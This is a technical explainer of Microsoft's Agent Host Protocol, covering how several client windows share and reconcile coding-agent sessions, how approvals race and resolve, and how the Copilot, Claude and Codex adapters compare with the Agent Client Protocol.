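Microsoft's *Changeset Channel* describes each file by its state before and after the edit. A new file has only an "after" state, a deleted file has only a "before" state, and a renamed file has a different address in each. This format does not require Git commits or branches. A host that uses Git can offer a changeset of uncommitted changes or a comparison with the main branch, and a host without Git can omit them.

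The host also lists the available actions, called *operations*. These might include "stage", which marks changes for the next Git commit, "revert", and "create-pr", which opens a pull request for colleagues to review. The host specifies whether each operation applies to the whole changeset, one file or a range of lines. The client displays whatever the host offers, so it needs no Git logic of its own.

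If an operation comes with a confirmation message, the client must show it and wait for the developer to accept. The client then sends the `invokeChangesetOperation` command. It should not update the screen before the host reports the result, for example by immediately removing a reverted file. The host performs the operation and sends the resulting changes as actions, so other subscribed clients can also see when a pull request is in progress or a revert has failed.

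### The active client provides tools

Several clients can follow the test fix, send messages and approve commands. In version 0.4.0, however, only one client at a time can be the session's *active client*, which provides tools from outside the host. In the earlier example of an extension that looks up a test's past failures, the agent could use the lookup only while the editor window was the active client.

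A window can claim the active client role when it creates the session, or later with `session/activeClientChanged`. The claim includes a list of the window's tools, and the window sends a new list if the developer installs or removes an extension. If another client already has the role, the host should reject the claim. When the active client disconnects, the host should automatically free the role so that another client can take over.

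The host marks each call to the lookup tool with the ID of the client that owns it, and it should reject a result from any other client. The host typically moves these calls to `running` without asking for approval, so any check would have to happen in the client. If the laptop disconnects during the lookup, the host may wait a reasonable time and then report that the tool failed.

A phone that only displays the conversation does not need to be the active client, so the developer can approve a command on the phone while the laptop keeps providing the lookup tool. The limit is a problem mainly when two clients both provide tools, such as an editor window with extensions and a separate program that controls a browser. Microsoft may have relaxed the limit since June. VS Code's architecture page now refers to tools from "connected clients" and does not mention a limit of one.

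## How several windows stay in agreement

When the Agent Host is on a remote server, the developer's window would feel slow if it waited for the host's reply to each click before updating the screen. AHP therefore lets a client change its own copy of the session immediately and correct it later if necessary. Microsoft's *Write-Ahead Reconciliation* describes this method. "Write-ahead" refers to the change a client makes before the host confirms it, and "reconciliation" refers to making the two copies match again.

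### What a window displays

For each channel it subscribes to, a client keeps a *confirmed state*, which includes only actions that have come back from the host. It also keeps a list of *pending actions*, which it has sent but not yet received back. To decide what to display, the client applies the pending actions in order to the confirmed state. Microsoft calls the result the *optimistic state*.

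If C is the confirmed state, p₁ to pₙ are the pending actions and R is the reducer, then:

```
optimistic state = R(… R(R(C, p₁), p₂) …, pₙ)
```

The optimistic state is C when nothing is pending. Suppose a session has the title "Failing test" and the developer renames it "Date parser bug". Until the rename comes back from the host, C still contains the old title and p₁ is the rename. The window displays R(C, p₁), which has the new title.

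The client recalculates the optimistic state each time instead of storing it. To undo an action, it can delete the action from the list and recalculate, so it needs no code for reversing each type of change.

Each client numbers its actions with `clientSeq`, just as the host numbers its messages with `serverSeq`. When the host returns a client's action, it includes the client's ID and the original `clientSeq`, so the client can recognize the action as its own.

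### What a client does with each message

When the host sends a client's own action back, the client removes it from the front of the pending list and applies it to the confirmed state, usually with no visible change. In Microsoft's example, a client starts a turn and displays it at once. The host then sends the action to every client as message 10, and the first client moves the turn from its pending list to its confirmed state.

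Message 11 in that example contains the first text from the agent. It comes from the host, so both clients treat it as someone else's action and apply it to their confirmed states. A client with pending actions then reapplies them on top. Microsoft calls this *rebasing*, a term also used in Git for replaying one's own commits on top of newer ones. If the developer's rename is still pending when the text arrives, the window displays both the text and the new title.

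The host can also reject an action by returning it with a `rejectionReason`, such as "no active turn to cancel". The client then removes the action from the pending list without applying it, and the change disappears from the screen. The client can optionally show the reason to the user.

A programmer should check for rejection first, even though Microsoft lists it last. A rejected action still has the client's own ID, so a program that followed Microsoft's order could mistake it for a successful action and apply it.

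An invalid action gets no reply if it was sent to a chat that no longer exists, because the host must ignore it, according to Microsoft. The action would then stay on the pending list indefinitely, but the session channel carries a notice when a chat has gone, so a client can discard its copy of the chat along with anything pending.

### Two people answer the same approval request

Microsoft's *Connecting to Multiple Hosts* mentions connecting to a teammate's host as one use of AHP. Suppose the developer has the test fix open in an editor window and a teammate has it open in a browser window. The agent asks to run `npm test`. The developer approves, but the teammate denies the request before the approval reaches the browser.

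| Step | Event | Editor window displays | Browser window displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both windows receive message 60, the approval request | Approval prompt | Approval prompt |
| 2 | The developer approves | Running (approval pending) | Approval prompt |
| 3 | The teammate denies | Running (approval pending) | Cancelled (denial pending) |
| 4 | The host accepts the approval and sends it out as message 61 | Running (approval pending) | Cancelled (denial pending) |
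| 5 | The host rejects the denial and returns it as message 62 | Running (approval pending) | Cancelled (denial pending) |
| 6 | Both windows receive message 61 | Running | Running (denial pending) |
| 7 | The browser window receives message 62 | Running | Running, perhaps with the reason for the rejection |

Only the first answer to a tool call counts, because the host must reject any answer that arrives when the call is not in the `pending-confirmation` state. Once the host accepts an approval, the tool call is `running`, so the host rejects a later denial. Microsoft's *AHP and the Agent Client Protocol* compares this to a *mutex*, a lock that lets only one part of a program use something at a time.

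"First" means first to reach the host. If the teammate had clicked earlier but a slower connection had delayed the denial until after the approval arrived, the approval would still have taken effect. The host does not give denials priority over approvals.

At step 6, the browser applies the approval and then replays the pending denial. Microsoft defines a denial only for a tool call awaiting an answer, so the reducer should leave a running call unchanged. Reducers can handle this without an error. The reducer in the Agent Host Protocol's Rust library, for example, has a separate result for an action it recognizes but that changes nothing.

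From step 3 until step 6, the browser shows the command as cancelled, even though the host may already be running it. On a good connection this lasts a fraction of a second, but on a phone with a weak signal it could last much longer. This is harmless for a test run, but if the command deletes files, the teammate may think they have stopped it when they have not. They can still cancel the turn, as any client can, but some files may already be gone.

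The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the denial had reached the host first, the editor window would have briefly shown `npm test` as running, but the command would never have started, because a client's prediction changes only what that client displays. The host runs the command, and only after accepting the approval.

The rule may have a gap. A running tool call that needs another permission goes back to `pending-confirmation`, so if the teammate's answer to the first request arrives then, the host could accept it as an answer to the second. The host would need a further check to tell the two requests apart.

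VS Code also has to handle this kind of race when Try Again is selected in two windows for the same failed turn. Only one window can resume the turn. According to a 26 August commit message reproduced by Navigara, the other window keeps following it.

### Why most changes fit together

Microsoft argues that rebasing is simple because most session actions are append-only, meaning they add a turn, some text or a tool call without changing what is already there. If a client has started a turn and new text arrives from the host, the turn still exists and the pending action still makes sense.

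This is true of the text fragments that make up most of the traffic, but only the host can send those, and a client rebases only its own actions. Microsoft's *Actions*, which uses the names from before chats had their own channels, lists 20 session actions that a client can send. Starting a turn and queuing a new message clearly add something. Most of the rest change or remove something that already exists, such as the title, the model or a queued message.

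The argument is stronger if it rests on Microsoft's other reason, that the actions usually affect independent data. Renaming a session is not an append, but it doesn't affect the text of a reply, so the rename and the reply can happen in either order. Problems start when two clients change the same thing.

### When two clients change the same thing

Suppose the developer and the teammate choose different models at the same time. The host sends out the developer's choice as message 70 and the teammate's as message 71. Both choices are valid, so the host accepts both, and the teammate's replaces the developer's. Other settings work the same way, but for approvals the host keeps the first answer.

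The developer briefly sees the model they chose, and then the teammate's model replaces it. The browser shows the teammate's choice throughout because it reapplies that choice after message 70 arrives. Both windows end up the same, as AHP is designed to ensure, but the developer's next turn will use the teammate's model, and the developer gets no rejection explaining the change.

Steering messages can be lost in the same way, which is more serious. A chat holds only one steering message at a time, and a new one replaces it. If the developer sends "Don't change the test itself" and the teammate then sends "Use Node.js 20" before the host passes the first message to the model, the agent never receives the developer's instruction. Queued messages are safer because each has its own ID, and a new one goes to the end of the queue.

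Some actions replace a whole list, but in most cases only one party can send the new list, so two versions cannot conflict. Only the host replaces the list of its own tools, and the active client replaces the list of tools it provides. While a tool is running, its partial output is also replaced as a whole, but only by the host or the client that is running the tool.

Any client can reorder the queue, so under AHP the host keeps any queued messages that the client's new order leaves out and puts them at the end. Suppose the queue contains messages A, B and C, but the browser has not yet received C. If the teammate moves B to the front, the browser sends the order B, A, and the host changes the queue to B, A, C. The host also ignores the IDs of messages that have already left the queue. If two people reorder the queue at once, the later order replaces the earlier one, but no message is lost.

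The append-only argument is weakest when a client deletes part of a conversation. The `chat/truncated` action removes every turn after a chosen point, usually so that the user can edit an old message and send it again. It also drops any turn in progress. Microsoft's argument depends on a turn still existing when a pending action refers to it, but truncation may have removed that turn. If the teammate approves a command in a turn that the developer has just removed, the host should reject the approval because no tool call is waiting for it.

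Two people could also send messages to an idle chat at the same moment. Each window would show its own message starting a turn, but a chat can run only one turn at a time. Microsoft's list of actions the host must or should reject does not mention a second `chat/turnStarted`, so hosts might handle it in different ways. A client could avoid the problem by always queuing its messages, since the host should start a queued message immediately if the chat is idle.

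### When two clients cancel the same turn

Microsoft's example of a true conflict is two clients cancelling the same turn, where Microsoft says the host's version wins. The host accepts the first cancellation and must reject the second, because no turn is active by the time it arrives. This is hardly a conflict, since both people wanted the turn to stop and it did. A client would do better to hide the error message.

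A cancellation that arrives just as the turn finishes is harder to handle. Suppose "update the changelog" is waiting in the queue. If the cancellation reaches the host first, the request stays queued, because VS Code's host does not start the next message after a cancelled turn, according to another commit message that Navigara reproduces. If the turn finishes first, the host starts a new turn for the changelog, and the late cancellation arrives during that turn instead of the one the user meant to cancel.

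The cancellation includes the ID of the turn it was meant for, so the host can tell whether it applies to the active turn. But Microsoft's rule requires the host to reject a cancellation only when no turn is active. A host that checked nothing else might stop the work on the changelog.

Sharing reducers also means a badly formed action can fail everywhere. When VS Code adopted AHP 1.0.0, one of its tests cancelled a turn without including the turn's duration, which the new version requires. The reducer calculated an invalid date and stopped with an error, so the cancellation never took effect. The mistake was in the test, but another company's client could presumably make it too.

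### Catching up after a lost connection

A client that loses its connection opens a new one and sends a `reconnect` request with its ID, its list of channels and the last `serverSeq` it received. The host keeps recent messages in a *replay buffer*. Suppose the client's last `serverSeq` was 42 and the host has since sent messages 43 and 44, both of which add text to a reply. If both messages are still in the buffer, the host returns them in its response, and the client applies them in order.

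If the client has been away so long that the buffer no longer goes back to message 43, the host sends a fresh snapshot of each channel. In Microsoft's example, the snapshots are numbered 50 because they cover everything through message 50. The client replaces its confirmed state with these snapshots and applies only messages after 50.

Microsoft's *Subscriptions* describes the same cutoff for a client's first subscription to a channel. If the client applied message 50 to a snapshot that already included it, part of the agent's reply would appear twice.

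The `reconnect` request contains one number for all the client's channels, so the host evidently numbers messages across channels. A client that follows one chat might receive messages 43, 47 and 52 without having missed any, so it cannot detect a lost message by looking for gaps. It can send a `ping` request to check that the connection still works. According to Microsoft, pings also stop proxies and similar equipment from closing a quiet connection, for example while an approval prompt waits for an answer.

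When the host replays messages, it also lists any channels it cannot resume. The developer may have deleted a session in the meantime, or the client may have lost permission to view it. The client should then unsubscribe from those channels.

A replay, like a snapshot, leaves out announcements such as `root/sessionAdded`. It also leaves out messages from channels that have no state, so a client that was receiving diagnostic logs will have a gap in them.

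The client should use the same ID each time it connects, because a tool call from before the interruption may still be waiting for a result from that ID. By default, Microsoft's Rust library keeps the ID only in memory, so it is lost when the program restarts. Microsoft recommends saving the ID in the system's keychain or in a file.

The Rust library also protects against code that still refers to an old connection. It counts the connections to each host, and after a reconnection it refuses to send actions through an object created for an earlier one. The program has to request a new object first.

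### Pending actions do not survive a reconnection

After a reconnection, the client clears its pending actions, whether it received a replay or a snapshot. For example, the connection might drop just as the developer approves `npm test`. If the approval reached the host, its effect is in the replay or the snapshot, and the window shows the command as running or finished. If it didn't, the developer has to answer the approval prompt again.

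A lost chat message is more annoying, because its text disappears from the conversation. A well-designed client would put the text back in the input box, though AHP's reconciliation rules do not require this.

Sending the pending actions again could duplicate some of them, because the host may already have received them. After a replay, a client could look for its own ID and `clientSeq` numbers to find out which ones arrived. A snapshot shows only the current state, so the client might not be able to tell from it. Resending an old approval could also be unsafe, since the developer may have changed their mind during an hour offline.

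## How Copilot, Claude and Codex are connected to the host

The adapters that translate each harness's events into AHP's common form also pass the developer's requests to Copilot, Claude or Codex.

### What an adapter has to do

Every adapter provides the same small set of functions, which Microsoft calls the `IAgent` interface. In May 2026 it had eight:

| Function | What the host uses it for |
|---|---|
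| `getDescriptor` | Getting a description of the agent |
| `listModels` | Finding out which models the agent offers |
| `listSessions` | Finding saved sessions |
| `createSession` | Starting a session and getting its address |
| `sendMessage` | Passing on "fix the failing test" and any attachments |
| `respondToPermissionRequest` | Telling the harness whether it may run `npm test` |
| `changeModel` | Switching the session to another model (optional) |
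| `abortSession` | Stopping the current turn |

The list is short because the harness handles most tasks itself. For example, the list has no function for calling a language model. According to Microsoft's *Design Decisions*, each harness makes its own model requests with its own credentials, and the host never calls a model directly for an agent session.

The interface has probably grown since May. Navigara's *TylerLeonhardt* (2026) reproduces a commit message from August that mentions an `authenticate` function in the Claude adapter.

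Inside the host, an *event mapper* turns the harness's events into AHP actions. Microsoft has a "hard rule" that the actions must not depend on which agent produced them.

The rule also makes clients easier to test. A programmer can start Microsoft's standalone server with the `--enable-mock-agent` option and connect to a mock agent. A client that can display the mock agent's actions should be able to display the same kinds of action from Copilot or Claude.

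### How one terminal command reaches the window

Suppose the model in the test-fix session asks to run the tests. The harness might report this with an event like the following one, which is simplified and has invented field names:

```json
{
  "event": "tool_requested",
  "id": "call-7",
  "tool": "bash",
  "arguments": { "command": "npm test" }
}
```

Another harness might call its terminal tool `shell` and put the command in a field named `cmd`. The adapter for each harness knows these details. It recognizes `bash` as a terminal tool, extracts the command and writes the text that the developer will see. The host can then send an action like this:

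```json
{
  "type": "chat/toolCallReady",
  "turnId": "t1",
  "toolCallId": "call-7",
  "invocationMessage": "Running npm test",
  "toolInput": "npm test",
  "confirmationTitle": "Run in terminal"
}
```

Microsoft's *Actions Reference* gives "Run in terminal" as an example title for the approval prompt. The tool call also has a `toolKind` of `terminal`, which makes the window display a code block with output. For a file edit, the action can include the proposed changes so the developer can preview them.

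When the developer approves the command, the window sends `chat/toolCallConfirmed`, and the host passes the answer to the adapter's `respondToPermissionRequest` function. The harness runs the command and reports the result in another event, which the mapper turns into `chat/toolCallComplete`. The window can then display "Ran npm test" without any code specific to `bash`.

AHP also has a field for how the command got permission. Microsoft defines three values: `user-action` if someone approved it, `setting` if a saved setting did, and `not-needed` if it required no approval. A teammate who opens the session later could use this field to check whether anyone approved the command.

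In May, `respondToPermissionRequest` accepted only yes or no, although AHP lets a host offer choices such as approving a tool for the whole session. Either another part of the host had to store any broader choice, or Microsoft has since extended the function.

Developers also have to trust the adapter's wording, because a bad description of a long command could lead them to approve something they did not intend. The `toolInput` field contains the original input, but this helps only if the client displays it.

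### What the three harnesses share

AHP standardizes the session that clients see but, as Lourens and colleagues point out, not how an agent reasons, manages context or calls tools. If Copilot and Claude both try to fix the test, they may read different files and summarize their histories at different points, even if they use the same model. AHP has a standard place for a model's reasoning text, but the harness determines what goes there.

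*Hooks*, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work, also differ. A hook might format a file after each edit, for example. According to VS Code, harnesses on the same host do not share a format for hooks, so a team that uses a Claude hook to format its code can't assume that the hook will also run in a Copilot session. The available models, slash commands and approval modes can differ too.

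Microsoft says that a new agent needs only a new adapter, with no changes to the client. That seems right for displaying the agent's work, but too strong for accounts and menus. VS Code's client contains code that labels ChatGPT as a source of models for Codex, and text that helps users set up Claude and Codex accounts. Another company's client might need its own versions of these.

### Copilot

The Copilot adapter runs inside the Agent Host. It uses the GitHub Copilot SDK, which starts and manages a separate process, called a *child process*, to run the agent. If the child process crashes, the turn will probably fail, but the host and the sessions on other harnesses should keep running.

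Copilot is now the default for new sessions in VS Code. Microsoft also uses the SDK in Visual Studio, its separate, older development environment. The *Visual Studio July Update* (2026) introduced a preview agent built on the SDK, partly because users had asked for Copilot to behave more consistently across products.

Some VS Code features work only with Copilot. One is *canvases*, interactive displays that the developer and the agent can both use. Another is an experimental feature that lets the agent operate desktop applications on macOS and Windows.

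### Claude

The Claude adapter loads Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. It translates Claude's sessions, tools, permissions and helper agents into their AHP equivalents, and keeps Claude's slash commands and hooks. The harness also reads a project's existing Claude configuration, so a team that uses Anthropic's agent elsewhere should not have to set it up again.

VS Code now enables Claude by default, although an administrator can block it. VS Code may still have to download Anthropic's SDK the first time a developer uses Claude. An August commit message describes a banner that offers the download, so that VS Code does not fetch the SDK at startup without asking. Once the developer agrees, VS Code can download later versions without asking again.

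To use Anthropic's agent loop, a developer has to choose Claude from the harness menu before sending the first message. Selecting a Claude model in a Copilot session does not switch to the Claude harness. The editor window shows the harness's name in front of the chat title, and the Agents window shows it in the background of the message box.

Anthropic also publishes a separate extension called Claude Code, which adds its own interface to VS Code. Anthropic recommends this extension for using Claude Code in the editor. It works with any paid Claude subscription, so subscribers don't need an API key (a secret code that gives a program access to a company's models, with usage charged to the key owner's account).

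### Codex

The July release notes listed Codex beside Copilot and Claude as an agent that the host runs, but Codex's connection is less finished. In late November, VS Code's documentation still described it as experimental and off by default. The next version's release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.149*, mention no change to this.

The older of the two ways to use Codex is to install OpenAI's Codex extension, which makes Codex available in the Chat view. In February, this also required Copilot Pro+, one of GitHub's more expensive subscriptions (VS Code, 2026). The extension now has its own sign-in instructions.

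The newer integration uses the Agent Host and does not need the extension. The setting `chat.agentHost.codexAgent.enabled` adds Codex to the Agents window. To use the same integration in the Chat view, the developer must also turn on `chat.editor.codex.preferAgentHost` and restart VS Code. The host's version then replaces the extension's entry in the menu, because each window offers only one version of Codex.

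According to VS Code, a Codex session can move between the Chat view and the Agents window only with the experimental Agent Host integration. A developer who mainly wants that ability needs the host's version, even though the Codex extension is more established.

OpenAI offers other companies several ways to build on Codex. One is the Codex App Server, which OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* describes as a two-way JSON-RPC interface to the harness that OpenAI's own Codex products use. OpenAI's *Codex as a platform* recommends it for products with a built-in agent because it can keep conversations open. The App Server would suit an Agent Host adapter well, but VS Code's setup guide does not specify whether the adapter uses it.

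### Who pays for the model

Developers choose the harness separately from the account that pays for its model. For example, they can run Anthropic's harness on a GitHub Copilot subscription. The account determines who bills them and which usage limits apply. If they use a model provider's own credentials, that provider's data-handling rules also apply.

| | Copilot | Claude | Codex on the Agent Host |
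|---|---|---|---|
| Software | GitHub Copilot SDK | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Codex |
| Status in late November 2026 | Default for new sessions | On by default | Experimental, off by default |
| Where it appears | Chat view and Agents window | Chat view and Agents window | Agents window, and the Chat view with a second setting |
| GitHub subscription | Copilot | Copilot | Copilot Pro+ |
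| Other ways to get models | The developer's own key (experimental) | A Claude API key or another supported Claude account option | A ChatGPT account, including a free one |

Using Codex requires the right subscription and at least one extra setting, though Microsoft's advertising makes this sound simpler. In the October notes for version 1.144, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Microsoft told people who preferred Claude Code's harness or Codex to "just use those instead" with their Copilot subscription.

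In the Agents window, *Visual Studio Code 1.122* still required the Local harness for models that developers accessed with their own key. Version 1.129 made these models available in Copilot sessions on the Agent Host. This can help a company that already has a contract with a model provider or runs a model on its own servers.

The same release fixed sign-in for companies that get Copilot through their own GitHub Enterprise address. The Agent Host had sent every Copilot sign-in to github.com, so developers at those companies could not sign in. VS Code now sends both the sign-in and the request for a Copilot access token to the company's address. This works for the Copilot and Claude harnesses.

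A long agent session can outlast the token that gives it access to a model. In September, Tyler Leonhardt, who works on VS Code's sign-in code, added a way to renew some GitHub tokens during a session, according to commit messages that Navigara reproduces. The change covers people who sign in to GitHub through a Microsoft work account. AHP now passes on when a sign-in expires, and the Copilot SDK can request a new token.

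### Switching providers during a Claude session

Since version 1.133, released on 12 August, a developer can switch a Claude session between Copilot and Anthropic. The model menu has a group for each, and the same model can appear in both. If the developer has the agent fix the test with a model from the Copilot group, then selects an Anthropic model for a difficult follow-up, the first turn is billed through Copilot and the second through the developer's Anthropic account.

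According to Leonhardt's commit message, each entry in the menu has an ID that combines the model with its provider. If the developer picks another model from the same provider, the host can change it without restarting anything. If the provider is different, the host waits for the developer's next message, then restarts Claude's process with a connection to the new provider. The conversation continues in the same session.

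The host removes the provider's name from the ID before forwarding the request, because neither service would recognize the combined form. During review, the team found that the code could mistake the model's group label for the agent's name. A new Claude session using a model from the Copilot group might then have looked for an agent called `copilot` instead of `claude`. The final version stores the group label and the agent name separately.

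Switching providers can also change who receives the developer's code, because the next prompt normally includes earlier parts of the conversation. A team that has approved only one provider should check the model's group before each switch, since the same model name may appear in both groups.

Codex has a similar menu, with one group for Copilot and another for ChatGPT. VS Code saves the chosen provider with the session.

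### Working without a GitHub account

Originally, the Agents window would not open until the developer signed in to GitHub, even if they had their own Claude account. VS Code now has experimental support for using Claude or Codex without signing in to GitHub. The developer needs Claude credentials or a ChatGPT account, and the menu then lists only the models available through those. The browser version of the Agents window still requires a GitHub sign-in.

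At first, VS Code looked for configuration files on the computer to check whether someone had a usable account. Leonhardt wrote that, as a result, some paying Claude customers saw a Copilot sign-in screen, while some people with no account saw agents they could not use.

In August, Leonhardt replaced the guess with information from each agent's SDK. The adapter reports whether the SDK is missing, downloading or ready. If the SDK is ready but offers no models, VS Code treats the developer as having no account. An early version reported that the SDK was ready before the list of models had arrived, so VS Code could have shown a paying customer a message that no account was found. The adapter now sends the list before it reports that the SDK is ready.

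### Changing harness partway through a task

A *handoff* continues a task in another harness and carries over the conversation. Only sessions on the older Local harness can start one, but Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions on the host can receive one. The developer could move a test fix from Local to Claude, but not from Copilot to Claude.

Microsoft does not give a reason. Different history formats would not explain it on their own, because the Local harness presumably has its own format too, and its sessions can still move. Microsoft may have prioritized moving people off Local. For now, the first choice of harness matters more than the first choice of model, because the developer can change the model later. A handoff may also change the available tools and permissions, so the developer should check that the new agent can finish the task.

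Version 1.145, released on 4 November, added a partial alternative. The preview setting `chat.agentHost.multipleChatProviders.enabled` lets one session contain chats on different harnesses. Previously, every chat in a session had to use the same harness. The developer could now let Copilot fix the test and open a Claude chat beside it to review the fix.

The Claude chat starts without Copilot's conversation, so the developer has to explain what to review. Agents on the host have a tool for reading another session's recent messages, which could save some copying. For a review, though, it may be better to leave out the first agent's explanation so that the second agent judges the code itself.

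Each chat has its own model, role and permission level. If the developer lets Copilot run commands without asking, that permission does not extend to Claude. A chat also keeps its harness and history if the developer moves it.

In notes reposted by Releasebot, Microsoft also suggests giving Codex and another agent the same task and comparing the results. Running them in separate sessions, each with its own worktree, would be safer because chats in one session normally share a folder. VS Code has a comparison feature, nicknamed Agent Bake-Off, that sends one prompt to several models and harnesses.

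## How open the protocol is, and how it relates to the Agent Client Protocol

Microsoft built the Agent Host's Copilot and Claude adapters on those agents' own SDKs rather than on the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an existing open standard for connecting coding agents to editors. Zed Industries, which makes the Zed code editor, introduced ACP in August 2025, with Google's Gemini CLI as the first agent to use it. Microsoft argues that AHP does a different job and that the two protocols can work together.

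### What each protocol connects

ACP connects one editor to one agent. Without it, the makers of an agent would have to write separate code for every editor they wanted to support. *The Agent Client Protocol Arrives in Microsoft Terminal* (2026) explains that the editor starts a local agent as a subprocess and exchanges JSON-RPC messages with it. Zed's *Agent Client Protocol* lists about 50 compatible agents, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex. JetBrains supports ACP in its editors. According to Zed, programmers had written ACP plugins for Neovim and Emacs by October 2025.

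Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. In the earlier example, an MCP server could look up the test's past failures in the company database. An ACP editor can send the agent a list of MCP servers at the start of a session, so the developer does not have to set them up again for each agent.

| | MCP | ACP | AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects | An agent to tools and data | An editor to an agent | Several clients to a host that runs agents |
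| Use in the test fix | Looking up past failures | Sending the request to the agent and returning its reply | Showing the same session on a laptop and a phone |
| Creator | Anthropic | Zed | Microsoft |

### One prompt through AHP and ACP

In Microsoft's design, AHP operates above the host and ACP can operate below it. Suppose a host runs Gemini CLI through ACP, and the developer has the session open on a laptop and a phone. The test fix would involve these messages:

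| Event | Between the clients and the host (AHP) | Between the host and the agent (ACP) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the fix | `chat/turnStarted` | `session/prompt` |
| The agent starts its reply | `chat/delta` | `session/update` |
| The agent asks to run `npm test` | `chat/toolCallReady` | `session/request_permission` |
| The developer approves on the phone | `chat/toolCallConfirmed` | A response to the permission request |
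| The tests finish | `chat/toolCallComplete` | `session/update` |
| The agent finishes | `chat/turnComplete` | A response to `session/prompt` |

The host translates in both directions. The agent has only one ACP client, the host, however many devices the developer connects. It therefore receives one answer to each permission request, and one `session/cancel` message if someone cancels the turn.

### How different the two protocols are

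The Agent Client Protocol overview for version 2 describes an agent with one client and lists no method for a second client to join a session in progress. An agent that accepted two editors at once would need its own rules for deciding which editor's approval counts.

Contrary to Microsoft's June comparison, ACP does specify how a client reconnects. The `session/resume` method, which reconnects a client to an existing session, became stable in April, according to the Agent Client Protocol announcements. Another method, `session/load`, also replays the conversation. AHP is still more precise, because a client can request just the messages it missed.

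Reconnecting is also less useful when the agent is the editor's subprocess. If the editor crashes during the second test run, the agent will probably stop too. The developer could get the conversation back through ACP but would lose the test run. To prevent this, the agent has to run outside the editor, as it does in the Agent Host.

ACP's maintainers published a draft of version 2 on 20 July, five days after VS Code 1.129, and it narrows the difference. In version 1, many programmers treated the response to a prompt as the end of the turn. In version 2, the response confirms only that the agent has accepted the message. The agent can then send updates at any time, including on background work the user did not start, and it reports separately when it is idle. Every message also has an ID. Ben Brandt of Zed, one of ACP's lead maintainers, wrote that the IDs make it easier to replay a conversation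 and could help several clients observe the same session.

Other parts of the draft resemble AHP. ACP's new format for file changes covers added, deleted and moved files, much as AHP's changesets do. The agent runs its own terminals, and the client only displays their output. If the agent needs a tool from the client, the Agent Client Protocol migration guide recommends an MCP server.

AHP allows much more than observing a session, though. With version 2, a teammate might be able to watch the test fix in a second editor. But if both people want to approve commands, queue messages and change the model, there need to be rules for when they disagree, and Brandt's announcement doesn't define any. Version 2 is also unfinished, and the migration guide now describes it as a preview that developers can build on but that may change.

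### ACP agents in VS Code

Microsoft wrote in June that the goal for AHP's reference implementation was a host that passes work to ACP-compatible agents. VS Code's host does not appear to accept arbitrary ACP agents yet. Lourens and colleagues describe no way to add one.

Zed's *Visual Studio Code* instead directs VS Code users to an extension called ACP Client, which has its own chat panel. A developer could use Gemini CLI this way, but an extension normally runs in the window's extension host, so closing the window would presumably stop the agent, as it did with VS Code's old harness.

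Microsoft supports ACP elsewhere. GitHub's *ACP support in Copilot CLI is now in public preview* (2026), published in January, explains how to start Copilot CLI as an ACP agent with `copilot --acp`. On 2 June, Microsoft released Intelligent Terminal, an experimental version of Windows Terminal that detects ACP agents on the computer and offers them in a side panel. A developer who has installed Gemini CLI can select it in Intelligent Terminal, but apparently not in VS Code's Agent Host.

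All three of the host's harnesses are on Zed's list, so Microsoft could in principle have connected them through one ACP adapter. It had a good reason not to, because it wanted each harness to keep its own features, and any that ACP does not cover would need a custom extension or be lost. But this doesn't explain why the host leaves out the many agents that have no dedicated adapter. Their users would probably accept a few missing features in return for sessions that survive closing the window.

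### Whether a second protocol was necessary

The best reason to have AHP is that a host can solve the coordination problem once for all agents. If ACP agents handled several clients themselves, the makers of about 50 agents would each have to write code for conflicting approvals, message order and missed updates. Some would do it badly, and two agents might settle the same conflict differently. AHP puts this code in the host, so agents can stay as simple as they are now.

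Unlike a single agent, a host also has to bring together sessions from several harnesses. Microsoft could have added this and AHP's channels to ACP, but that would have made ACP much larger, and most agents would not have needed the additions.

Microsoft could have built the host without inventing a new protocol for its clients. The host could have presented itself to each editor as an ordinary ACP agent and provided anything extra through custom methods, which ACP allows if their names start with an underscore. Editors that already support ACP could then have displayed the host's sessions with little new code, although they would have lacked AHP's immediate updates and rules for conflicts. As it stands, editor developers have to implement ACP to run most agents and AHP to show sessions from VS Code's host.

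The two-layer design makes sense technically, but for now VS Code gets most of the benefit. A general ACP adapter from Microsoft would also benefit the makers of other agents, and would make Microsoft's argument that the protocols belong together much more convincing.

### What Microsoft has published

Microsoft publishes AHP under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. It also publishes schemas, files that describe the format of each message so that a program can check it. *AHP Action Types*, for example, requires the record of an action's origin to include both `clientId` and `clientSeq`. Checking messages against a schema can reveal a missing field, but not that a host accepted a denial after it had already accepted an approval.

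Microsoft's *Clients* lists official libraries for Rust, TypeScript, Kotlin, Swift and Go. Microsoft generates the message types in all of them from the same TypeScript files, so the formats should match. Some libraries are less complete than others. The Kotlin one, for instance, left the developer to supply the network connection. A .NET library followed in August. NuGet's *Microsoft.VisualStudioCode.AgentHostProtocol 0.9.0* shows 40 downloads for its first release and no packages that depend on it.

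All six libraries are for building clients. A company that wants to build a host can reuse the message types and reducers, but it has to write the rest itself, including the replay buffer, the conflict checks and the adapters. It can use VS Code's host as a working example, because that code is public.

### The path to version 1.0.0

AHP changed quickly in its first months. An early specification from Microsoft gave the protocol version as 1 and warned developers not to rely on backward compatibility. Microsoft later adopted three-part version numbers and restarted below 1.0.0. The TypeScript library first appeared on 29 May, and DepScope's *@microsoft/agent-host-protocol* (2026) recorded seven versions by 20 July.

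The libraries are versioned separately from the protocol, which is why the .NET library could come out as 0.9.0 eight days after VS Code adopted AHP 1.0.0.

Microsoft's *Versioning* explains which protocol versions are compatible. Before 1.0.0, a client and a host could count on being compatible only if their middle version numbers matched, so a client that supported only 0.4.0 might fail with a host on 0.5.0. Since 1.0.0, all versions with the same first number should be compatible. Microsoft also advises clients to support a wide range of older versions, because developers can usually update their editor but may not control the host on a company server.

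New features normally begin as optional *capabilities*, which a later version can make compulsory. A host or client announces the capabilities it supports, and the other side checks before using them. VS Code's host put off supporting the protocol's new automation commands when it adopted AHP 1.0.0, so it did not announce them, and it returns an error if a client sends one anyway.

Besides breaking the forking of whole sessions, version 1.0.0 made an incompatible change to how a terminal reports that a command has ended, according to the commit message reproduced by Navigara. Previously, the terminal's state had an `exitCode` field for the number that a command normally returns when it finishes. Some commands end without one, so a client that waited for the number could show `npm test` as running forever. The state now indicates directly whether the command is running or has exited.

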